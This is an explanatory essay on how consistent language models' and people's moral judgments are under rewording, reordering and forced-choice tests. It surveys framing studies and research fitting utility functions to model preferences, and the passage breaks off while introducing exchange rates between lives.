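# Coherence and incoherence in an AI's moral judgments, and what they show about its values

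## What it means for moral judgments to be coherent, and how this is tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer moral questions. Suppose a man learns that a colleague, a single mother who is short of money, has been padding her expense claims. He asks a chatbot, "Should I report her?" The answer is no, because the sums are small and she could lose her job. The next day he describes the same facts in a new conversation and asks, "Should I keep quiet about it?" The answer is again no, this time because the money isn't hers and his silence would make him part of it. He can't follow both pieces of advice.

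A case like this raises two questions. The first is what the reversal shows about whether the model has moral values and, if it does, where they came from. The second is whether a good system would also reverse its judgment. People also change their moral judgments when the wording changes, so a system that follows human judgment faithfully might have to copy these reversals, or it might do better to resolve them. Both questions depend on what "coherent", "judgment" and "values" mean, and researchers use all three words in more than one way.

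### Kinds of coherence

The chatbot's reversal is a failure of consistency, which means giving the same judgment on the same case however someone puts the question. Coherence is the wider property that judgments on different cases, and on general principles, fit together. Tests of it target at least five different things:

- The same answer under rewording. A model that advises reporting a colleague who "padded her expenses" also advises it when she "claimed more than she had spent".
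- The same answer under reordering. If "report her" wins when it stands first of two options, it also wins when it stands second.
- Transitivity. If the model judges fraud worse than lying, and lying worse than breaking a promise, it judges fraud worse than breaking a promise.
- Responsiveness, meaning that an improvement to an option never makes the model favour it less. If the model favours reporting when the firm would only issue a warning, it still does when the firm would also help with the colleague's debts.
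- Agreement between professed principles and verdicts on cases. A model that endorses "never deceive an employer" does not help the colleague forge a receipt.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently, and an order effect is one caused by the sequence of cases or options. The term "presentation effect" covers both, along with changes caused by labels or format.

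A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Imagine a program that, asked which of two wrongs is worse, always picks the one that comes first in the alphabet. Its choices are transitive, and swapping the order of the options doesn't change them. But it judges tax evasion worse than theft, and reverses that judgment when theft is called "stealing". A process with no moral content can therefore still produce a transitive ranking, which is why *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral considerations.

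Real models can also pass one test of coherence and fail another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. After the researchers averaged out the effect of position, transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to a perfect 1. They also offered each model the same investment twice, once as Option A and once as Option B. Choosing each label equally often scores 1 on their index, and a 95–5 split scores 0.1. GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which both had perfect transitivity scores, scored 0.009 and 0.000. These were not moral choices, and Buchanan and Foster point out that favouring a label does no harm when the options are identical, but the same habit could decide the answer in a close moral dilemma.

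A model can also rank better and worse versions of an outcome correctly without responding consistently to the improvement when it compares them with other outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned each of 100 statements describing outcomes into a seven-rung ladder of weaker and stronger versions. When models compared two rungs of one ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then compared every rung with 30 outside statements and plotted how often it won. A curve passed if it never fell as the outcome improved, so win rates of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.48 going up the ladder would fail. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves passed. A single small dip is enough to fail a curve, but a model that ignored the improvements altogether would produce a flat curve and pass. A model that favours A over B, improved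 A over A, and B over improved A has also violated transitivity, but an ordinary transitivity test can easily miss this because triples drawn at random from a varied list of outcomes seldom include two versions of the same one.

*Language Model Moral Competence*, from the machine ethics research group MINT Lab, gathers some of the evidence on whether models' moral judgments stay the same under rewording and match their stated principles. Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models had strong leanings, choosing truth over loyalty about 93% of the time, yet even the best of them gave the same answer to only 60–80% of the dilemmas after rewording. Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire on abstract moral values and another on concrete cases. The models' answers within each questionnaire were about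 as consistent as people's. But their abstract answers barely predicted their concrete ones, accounting for 1–10% of the variation, compared with 17–38% in people. Both models are now old, and the human figure is not high either.

A related design keeps the principle fixed. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) prompted three fairly small models to reason within one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism (which judges acts by their outcomes), and gave them three variants of each scenario. They translated the replies into formal logic and checked pairs of replies for contradictions. The contradiction rate reached 78% in the worst combination of school and scenario, but some variants raised slightly different moral tensions, so part of that figure may be reasonable sensitivity to the question rather than inconsistency.

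### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of human writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it might follow a moral question with an answer, another question or an argument from a forum. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example replies, people's ratings, rewards or written principles. A moral leaning in the assistant could have come from either stage.

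In both cases the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *u*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature (τ) controls how random the draw is. Suppose "yes" scores one point higher than "no" and no other token is possible. The model then answers "yes" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, more than 99% of the time at 0.2, and always at zero. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a low temperature can make a slight preference look like a firm conviction.

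A model's "judgment" here means the share of occasions on which it gives a certain answer to a certain question. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from this idea and treat a model's values as a distribution of responses, not a single position. In one of their checks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the emoji that best fitted a tweet, a matter of taste with no moral content. Even at a temperature of 0.2, more than half of the items drew differing answers across five identical runs, whereas the same models' answers to mathematics problems hardly varied.

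A single reversal, like the one the man with the dishonest colleague saw, is therefore weak evidence, because both answers may have been random draws from the same distribution. To find out, a researcher would ask each version of the question many times. If the advice favours reporting in 12 of 20 runs under one wording and 9 of 20 under the other, chance could easily explain the gap. If the counts are 18 and 3, the wording is changing the advice, which is a presentation effect.

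### Forced choice and utility functions

Free-form advice is hard to count, so most tests use forced-choice questions, which make the respondent pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the model reads two descriptions of the state of the world and must reply with only "A" or "B" to show which it prefers. The researchers ask each question several times with the options in both orders, and the share of all the answers that favor an option is its preference probability. Forced choice makes large-scale comparison possible, but it also rules out replies such as "it depends" or "talk to her first", which may be what the model would have advised if it could answer freely.

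Pooling runs from both orders cancels a bias towards the first option, but it can also hide that bias. A model that picks reporting in 7 of 10 runs in either order has a preference probability of 0.7. So does a model that picks it in all 10 runs when it is listed first and in 4 of 10 when it is listed second. A model that always picks the first option scores exactly 0.5, so it looks indifferent.

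Once a researcher has preferences over many pairs, they can check whether those preferences fit on one scale. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome of any pair gets the higher number and ties get equal numbers. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists whenever the preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. When both conditions hold, one such function gives each outcome a number equal to how many outcomes in the set it is at least as good as, itself included. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x's number can't be lower. If x is strictly better, its count also includes x itself, which y's count does not, so its number is higher.

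Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 50 and 1,000, and neither set shows how much better one outcome is than another. The alphabetical program has a utility function, so having one does not mean that the chooser calculates anything. But no utility function can represent preferences that form a cycle. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, no three numbers can match those judgments. Economists have a standard argument, called the money pump, that a chooser with such a cycle can be led to pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started with less money.

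A model's preferences are measured as rates, so researchers have to decide how far above 50% a rate must be to count as a preference. Wasson and colleagues tried different standards on the same data. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning first. Each wrong broke one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. The researchers took the probabilities of the two answers from the first token. They tested each model at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of judgments. Of these, 36 fitted a single ranking of the principles when a bare majority counted as a preference, but only 8 did when the model had to side with the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

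The analysis also allowed for a model that switches between several transitive rankings. Such a mixture can produce a cycle even though no ranking in it has one. A model might pick x over y 60% of the time, y over z 60% of the time, and z over x 60% of the time, because it uses different rankings on different occasions. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of this kind, so switching between transitive rankings does not explain most of the disorder.

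In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared led the models either to rank the principles differently or to break transitivity in different places. Some of these changes may be small, because two closely ranked principles out of the seven trading places is enough to count. Others were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

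### Three meanings of "values"

Whether passing all these tests would show that a model has values depends on what "values" means, and people who disagree about the answer often mean different things by the word.

The least demanding meaning of coherence is a regular pattern in answers. Zhang and colleagues come close to this meaning when they define a model's values as a stable preference structure that shows up in its judgments across many contexts, and then estimate that structure from survey responses. A utility function fitted to forced choices also describes this kind of pattern. But not every regular pattern counts as coherence. The chatbot in the expenses case answered "no" both times, but that pattern had nothing to do with expenses or loyalty.

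"Values" can also mean dispositions that guide action. In this sense, a model values honesty if it acts honestly when carrying out tasks, such as filing accounts or answering an auditor, and not just when answering a questionnaire about honesty. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two philosophical accounts of desire that fit this sense. Dispositionalists hold that having a desire consists in being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy it. Interpretationists, among them Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that it consists in behaving in a way that others can interpret as rational given that desire. Both accounts cover everything a system would do, and replies of "A" or "B" are only a small part of that. Some philosophers also want to examine the system's internals. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat a model's internal representations and its dispositions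 to act as separate questions.

In the most demanding sense, values are commitments that the agent would endorse on reflection. Someone who holds a value in this way can notice that two of her verdicts conflict, see that as a problem and give one up for a reason. The main worry here is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitment. Haas and colleagues, whose argument *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) builds on, call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. A forced-choice result alone could not overturn that conclusion, because transitive answers are equally compatible with conviction and mimicry.

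Failing a coherence test isn't decisive either, because a person can sincerely hold a value and still misapply it when the wording misleads her. In well-known experiments about a disease outbreak and runaway trolleys, people changed their verdicts depending on how the cases were described or ordered, but few would conclude that those people had no moral values.

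## How consistent human moral judgments are

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. Participants had to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read these descriptions:

- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: there is a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

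A second group read the same introduction with different descriptions:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

If 200 of the 600 survive then 400 die, so A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. Yet McDonald, Graves and colleagues recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) that 72% of the first group favoured A and only 22% of the second favoured C. All four programs lead to 400 deaths on average, so the choice depends on how much risk to take with other people's lives. Reasonable people can disagree about that, but it is harder to defend taking the safe option when the description mentions survivors and the gamble when it mentions deaths.

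### Order effects and expertise

The best-known order effects involve trolley problems. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can save the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. In the Drop case, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor onto the track, so nobody has to touch him.

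In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers, who have argued about such cases since the 1960s, give steadier answers than other people. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

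| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The last column gives the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. Order mattered most for Switch. People who saw it first rated diverting the boxcar as slightly good on average, while people who had just judged Push or Drop rated it as slightly bad. When Switch came second instead of first, the share of participants who gave both cases the same rating rose from 24% to 45% for Switch and Push, and from 46% to 70% for Switch and Drop.

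The participants then answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. On the problem they saw first, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32% chose it when the options mentioned people saved. Among the non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap was larger, but the difference could be due to chance.

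Half of the participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds before each question and were asked to think of arguments on both sides and of how they might respond to other descriptions of the case. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the control group. Reflection changed some answers, since 39% of this group gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the control group. But order and wording affected their answers just as much. Familiarity with the problems, a claim to expertise and a previously stable opinion also made no detectable difference to these effects. Among the 99 philosophy professors in the trolley comparison who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second.

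The comparison between philosophers and others had enough participants to detect even a small difference, but the comparisons among subgroups of philosophers were less sensitive. A 15-second pause is also a poor substitute for years of work on a problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the result surprising, and they doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the central papers on trolley cases, would change her verdict if the cases came in a different order. According to *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, a later study by Wiegmann and Horvath (2020) found that philosophers were susceptible to framing in the disease problem but may be less prone than laypeople to four other framing effects.

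The order in which people see cases may affect which general principles they endorse, as well as their verdicts on the cases. Many philosophers explain the difference between Switch and Push by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In a 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had philosophers judge a series of cases and then asked them about the doctrine. Of those who saw Switch-type cases first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push-type cases first. A plausible explanation is that people who see Push first tend to rate the two cases alike, so there is no difference for the doctrine to explain.

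That result did not reappear in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The 2015 study did find that the choice of cases affected philosophers' views on a different principle. Of those who had judged Drop, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was better than harming someone less directly, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. So there is some evidence that the cases people see shape their principles, but it is much less consistent than the evidence about their judgments of the cases themselves. Any such effect matters for methods that adjust principles and case judgments to each other.

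### The size of framing effects

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 published experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral options in terms of either gains or losses. In experiments where each person saw only one version, the average effect was d = 0.50. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who reads one version scores higher than about 69% of the people who read the other, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. For a choice between two options, a standard conversion turns a d of 0.50 into a split of roughly 61% to 39% under one wording and the reverse under the other. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original result, the most famous framing effect, has a d of about 1.2, more than twice the average.

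Even the average is probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect, and the published results included suspiciously few small studies with weak effects and a cluster right at the threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to represent the studies they estimated were missing, which lowered d to 0.22. An effect of that size corresponds to about 55% of people choosing an option under one wording and 45% under the other. Any such correction is rough, because nobody knows what the unpublished studies found, but the effect stayed clearly above zero.

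The average also comes from a narrow set of cases. Of the 243 effects the researchers compared by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variants of it. The average effect was slightly smaller in scenarios that put no lives at risk (0.43 against 0.51), but there were only 25 of these, and the difference could be chance. The meta-analysis is therefore much better evidence about gambles with people's lives than about lying to a customer or reporting a colleague.

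### The dispute over reliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs not inferred from anything else, are justified without further argument. If someone judges an act wrong under one description and permissible under an equivalent one, at least one of the judgments is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. Framing effects occur in many circumstances, and informed people ought to know this. He concludes that in those circumstances a moral intuition is not justified until some further argument supports it.

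Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the existence of framing effects isn't enough to show that moral intuitions are unreliable. The argument also needs a high probability that a person would have formed an incompatible belief if the frame alone had been different. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error would be too high, but he had not worked out the actual chance.

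Demaree-Cotton estimated how often framing changes moral judgments by taking the difference between the groups in each experiment. In a study by Haidt and Baron (1996), a man sells a car and lies to the buyer about a defect. Participants judged the lie once with the buyer as a stranger and once with the buyer as a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, and when the friend came first, 66% did. By this method, order determined 22% of the judgments, and the other 78% would have stayed the same. Across 30 statistically significant effects, the share that would have stayed the same averaged 80%. Demaree-Cotton thinks this is probably reliable enough to give an intuition some initial justification.

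McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their minds. In the car example, a net change of 22 points could mean that 22% of people would switch, all in the same direction, or that 34% would switch in one direction and 12% in the other, so that 46% would change their answer. Demaree-Cotton's figure of 78% is therefore the highest share of stable judgments that the data allow. The true share could be as low as 54%, which is close to Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold.

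The gap between the minimum and the true number depends on how many people switch against the trend, which researchers can measure only by asking the same people twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

People sometimes change their answers when asked the same moral question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, changing only the characters' names. Participants changed their seven-point rating in 49% of cases. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or vice versa, and 54% of participants made at least one such reversal. Most of these changes don't look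 like considered changes of mind. People who reversed a judgment between the first two sessions were more likely to reverse again in a third, and people who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

Some people who change their answer when a moral question is reworded would have changed it even if the wording had stayed the same, so a within-person study that counts every change as a framing effect will exaggerate the effect of framing. But this instability is itself a reason to doubt the judgments, because two incompatible verdicts on the same act can't both be right, whatever caused them.

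A conference abstract, *Fallible but improvable* (2026), gives more encouraging figures. Its main experiment had 1,313 people rate five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The two ratings differed in 62% of the pairs, though this includes gaps of a single point, and the average gap in those pairs was about 1.7 points out of a possible five. When participants judged the cases again, they removed the inconsistency completely in 46% of the inconsistent pairs and left it as it was in 30%. People who saw both cases on one screen fully resolved 52% of their inconsistencies, compared with 38% for people who saw them on separate screens.

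Random fluctuation would make about as many pairs inconsistent as it made consistent. But the total inconsistency across all five pairs fell by 23% even in the separate-screen group, so people do seem to move towards consistency. Showing participants their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent may have helped a little more, but the extra improvement wasn't statistically significant. Some people who acknowledged a conflict in their answers still didn't resolve it.

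### Whether the wordings are really equivalent

All of these arguments depend on the two descriptions conveying the same facts. David Mandel has questioned whether they do in the disease problem. A participant might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, and the usual pattern of choices makes sense.

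Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Experts on framing effects know that the numbers are meant to be exact, yet they showed the same pattern as everyone else. If the wording carried extra information, it should also have influenced choices on the second problem as much as on the first, but those choices were closer to an even split. The second reason is less convincing, because someone who has just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording may read the next one more carefully, or may want to match their earlier answer.

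The objection is stronger for some other experiments. Two of the studies in Demaree-Cotton's survey changed the person facing the dilemma from "Jim" or "John" to "you". This shifted the share of participants giving a particular verdict by 25 to 34 percentage points. Participants know a good deal about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, but nothing about Jim's, so they may have had good reason to answer differently. The order of cases can also be informative. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) offer evidence that one trolley case draws attention to part of the causal structure of the next, and a philosopher could reasonably say that comparing cases is meant to do this.

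McDonald and colleagues think researchers have to decide case by case whether people are responding to a real difference in information. They point out that the answer doesn't change the measured size of the effects. It does affect what the effects show, because a person who responds to a real difference isn't being inconsistent.

Kahneman drew the more radical conclusion that in some cases no underlying preference lies behind the frame, and that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". If he is right, it makes no sense in those cases to ask which of a person's two answers is her real one. Experiments on how people compare acts offer him some support. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants and found that people could change their minds about which of two acts was morally better depending on how they were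 asked, for example whether they evaluated the acts together or separately. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports similar reversals and suggests that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot. Neither result shows that people construct all their moral judgments that way, and the evidence of order in those judgments makes that unlikely.

### Where people are coherent

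People's moral choices appear to be transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues, in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, tested 28 people individually, using the approach that Wasson and colleagues later adapted for language models. Every participant's choices were compatible with a single ranking of moral wrongs if a bare majority of choices counted as a preference. Everyone's choices were also compatible with a mixture of transitive rankings, which fitted the data best overall. A model in which people follow one ranking and rarely depart from it fitted poorly. Most participants ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrong and disloyalty as the least bad.

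The sample is small, but testing each person separately avoids the common mistake of finding a neat ranking in a group's average that no member holds. Language models did worse on the same kinds of test, although the comparison is not quite even. Researchers can read a model's choice probabilities directly, but they have to estimate a person's from repeated answers and allow for chance.

A larger experiment found even more consistency. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 people how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. In one version, fighting on with conventional weapons would kill 6 million soldiers and almost no civilians. Bombing cities would end the war sooner, and enough bombing to kill 4 million civilians would save almost all the soldiers. Participants could choose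 either extreme or something in between. Each judged 21 scenarios with different numbers of deaths, then judged them again after the story changed, for example to say that the soldiers had volunteered.

The researchers checked the answers against a standard from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if someone chooses outcome x when she could have had y, none of her other choices should imply that y is better than x, directly or through a chain of comparisons. A person could break this rule up to 152 times in 21 scenarios, and simulated participants who answered at random broke it a median of 61 times. Depending on the version of the story, 71% to 78% of the real participants never broke it. Some of them always picked the same extreme, which can't violate the rule. But among participants who chose compromises, 58% to 64% had no violations.

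Their judgments also changed in sensible ways when the facts did. The researchers fitted a formula to the average answers, with a weight of 0.5 meaning that civilians' and soldiers' lives counted equally. When neither group had wanted the war, the weight on civilians was 0.61. It rose to 0.80 if the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 if the civilians had supported the war. Compared with their choices when neither group had wanted the war, 69% of participants never shifted toward favoring a willing group over an unwilling one. When the researchers simulated participants by drawing answers at random from those real people had given to each scenario, fewer than 1% were this consistent.

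These findings are compatible with the framing research. Guzmán and colleagues changed the numbers and the circumstances, which are good reasons to change a judgment, but did not test different descriptions of the same facts. Someone can weigh lives consistently across 21 scenarios in one format and still give different weights if the questions mention survivors instead of deaths.

### Cases that resist presentation effects

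Presentation effects are also much weaker in some cases than in others. In a study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), the share of people who thought it acceptable to turn the trolley in Switch was 94% when that case came first and 78% when it came second. For Footbridge, which closely resembles Push, the shares were 46% and 48%. Demaree-Cotton concludes from this and similar studies that Footbridge is immune to order effects. "Resistant" is probably a better word, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman, using a much larger sample, found an effect on Push that was less than a third as large as the effect on Switch.

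A natural explanation for the asymmetry is that most people already think pushing someone to his death is bad, and seeing Switch first does little to change that. They are less sure about Switch, so seeing Push first can make it look like another killing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found similar variation in their stability study without any change of order. For a dilemma called Transplant, 8% of ratings crossed the midpoint from one week to the next, compared with 20% for one called Gas.

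Wording doesn't reliably change people's judgments about the standard trolley case. A 1996 study by Petrinovich and O'Neill found that people were more willing to divert the trolley when the question was worded in terms of saving the five rather than killing the one. But *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, which tested 1,040 people on the classic dilemma, found no significant difference between two frames, and a further test indicated that any effect was very small. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, studied judgments about which features of a case matter morally, rather than verdicts on the case, and found that they were also relatively resistant to framing.

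Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes, have a personal stake or face an extreme example. Demaree-Cotton infers that everyday moral judgments should be more stable than judgments about trolley problems, which researchers choose because they are strange and hard. This is a reasonable guess, and it would be surprising if rewording a question led many people to approve of torturing a child. But some evidence suggests that it doesn't extend to all ordinary moral opinions. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared people's answers to dilemmas across sessions, the correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Questionnaires about other moral cases and general moral statements had produced correlations between 0.44 and 0.82, so answers to dilemmas were not unusually unstable.

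### What a model would have to do to match people

A model that matched people would be inconsistent in the same cases they are. It would judge Switch about one point more harshly on a seven-point scale after seeing Push or Drop, but its judgment of Push would barely change. Describing outcomes as deaths instead of survivors would change many of its choices in the disease problem and have a modest effect in most other cases. When the wording stayed the same, its choices would loosely fit a ranking or a mixture of rankings. A model whose judgments shifted on Push but not on Switch would not be humanlike, even if it reversed itself as often as people do.

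It is better to compare human and model shifts in percentage points or points on the scale than in d. For humans, d is the shift in answers divided by the spread among different people. One model answering the same question many times may show hardly any spread, so a shift of a tenth of a point on the scale could produce a very large d.

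## The view that coherent choices show a model has values of its own

When a person's choices fit a single ranking, the obvious explanation is that she cares about some things more than others. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., February 2025) applies the same explanation to large language models and argues against the common view that they merely repeat opinions from their training text.

Suppose a model prefers a kayak to $10, and $10 to a cloud storage account. If it is only imitating text, its answers about kayaks might come from outdoor forums and its answers about storage from technology reviews, written by people who would disagree about a lot. Those two answers then wouldn't determine whether it prefers the kayak to the storage account. It also can't check its earlier answers to stay consistent, because each question comes in a new conversation. If thousands of answers collected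 this way still fit one ranking, and the ranking predicts the answers to further questions, it is reasonable to think that something in the model works like a ranking.

The ranking would also explain many choices with few numbers. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues describe a model's choices in all of these pairs with 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome.

### From forced choices to a utility function

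The 500 outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. For most experiments, the researchers asked each forced-choice question ten times at a temperature of 1, with the options in both orders. Asking about every pair would have taken too many queries, so they began with a random selection of pairs and fitted initial utilities. They then added pairs that looked close in value and contained outcomes the model had seldom compared. Close pairs are more informative because the model's choice is harder to predict, whereas almost any model will prefer the fall in poverty to the asteroid strike.

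For certain pairs, some models picked "A" in both orders, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as the model's way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o, for example, always took $10,000 over a car and always took the car over $1,000, but it picked "A" in both orders when the sum was $3,000. Indifference would be expected somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, although a weak preference overridden by a bias towards "A" would produce the same answers. Pooling both orders, which counts these answers as indifference, made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices across a wide range of models.

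To get from percentages to utilities, the researchers used a model of choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². On each occasion the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

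Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, so two outcomes with equal means give Φ(0), or 0.5. A computer looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed answers.

Suppose the mean utilities are 2 for a cure for a disease, 1 for a restored library and 0 for a kayak, each with a variance of 0.5. The variances of any two options add up to 1, so the bottom of the fraction is also 1. The model should choose the cure over the library with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84, and the library over the kayak just as often. It should choose the cure over the kayak with probability Φ(2), or about 0.98. If it chooses the cure over the kayak only 60% of the time, the utilities fit its choices badly, even though those choices contain no cycle.

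Changing the variances can't fix this. The gap between the cure and the kayak is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the denominator for that pair is at most the sum of the other two denominators. So if both neighbouring pairs are at 0.84, the formula gives the cure at least 0.84 against the kayak.

Mazeika and colleagues measured the fit by checking how often the utilities predicted the winner in pairs they had kept out of the fitting. This measure is more lenient than the formula because it checks only which option won, not how often. If a model chose the cure over the kayak 60% of the time, any prediction that the cure would win would count as correct. High accuracy shows that one ranking predicts which option a model favours, but not that it predicts how strongly.

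### What the 2025 experiments found

The researchers tested 23 models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They measured scale mainly by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that preferences became more orderly as the score rose. Larger models were more decisive, and their utilities predicted held-out choices better. The researchers also drew triples of outcomes at random and looked for cycles. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

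Another test involved uncertain outcomes. In a plain ranking only the order of the numbers matters, but choices between gambles also depend on the distances between them. If receiving $100 has a utility of 2 and receiving nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. A model should then prefer a certain outcome with a utility of 1.2 to the gamble, and the gamble to a certain outcome with a utility of 0.8. The larger the model, the closer its utilities for gambles came to these averages. The same was true when the question left the probabilities unstated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities for individual candidates winning. This pattern would be surprising if the model produced each answer by a separate act of imitation.

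The researchers also used linear probes. A probe learns a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes while reading a text, and uses it to predict something else, in this case the mean and variance of an outcome's utility. The model read each outcome by itself. In larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as accurately as the utilities fitted directly to the answers did. So those numbers contain information about an outcome's rank before the model faces a choice, although a probe can't show whether the model uses it to choose.

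Finally, the researchers replaced the choice between "A" and "B" with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. For the largest models, a ranking based on one kind of question could therefore often predict answers to another.

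### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known findings concern how models trade off the lives of different groups. For each group, the researchers collected preferences over different numbers of people and fitted a curve:

U = a ln N + b

N is the number of people, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for that group. Because of the logarithm, saving 10 people instead of 1 adds as much utility as saving 100 instead of 10. The exchange rate is the pair of numbers at which two groups have equal utility, so a model with those utilities would choose each option half the time.

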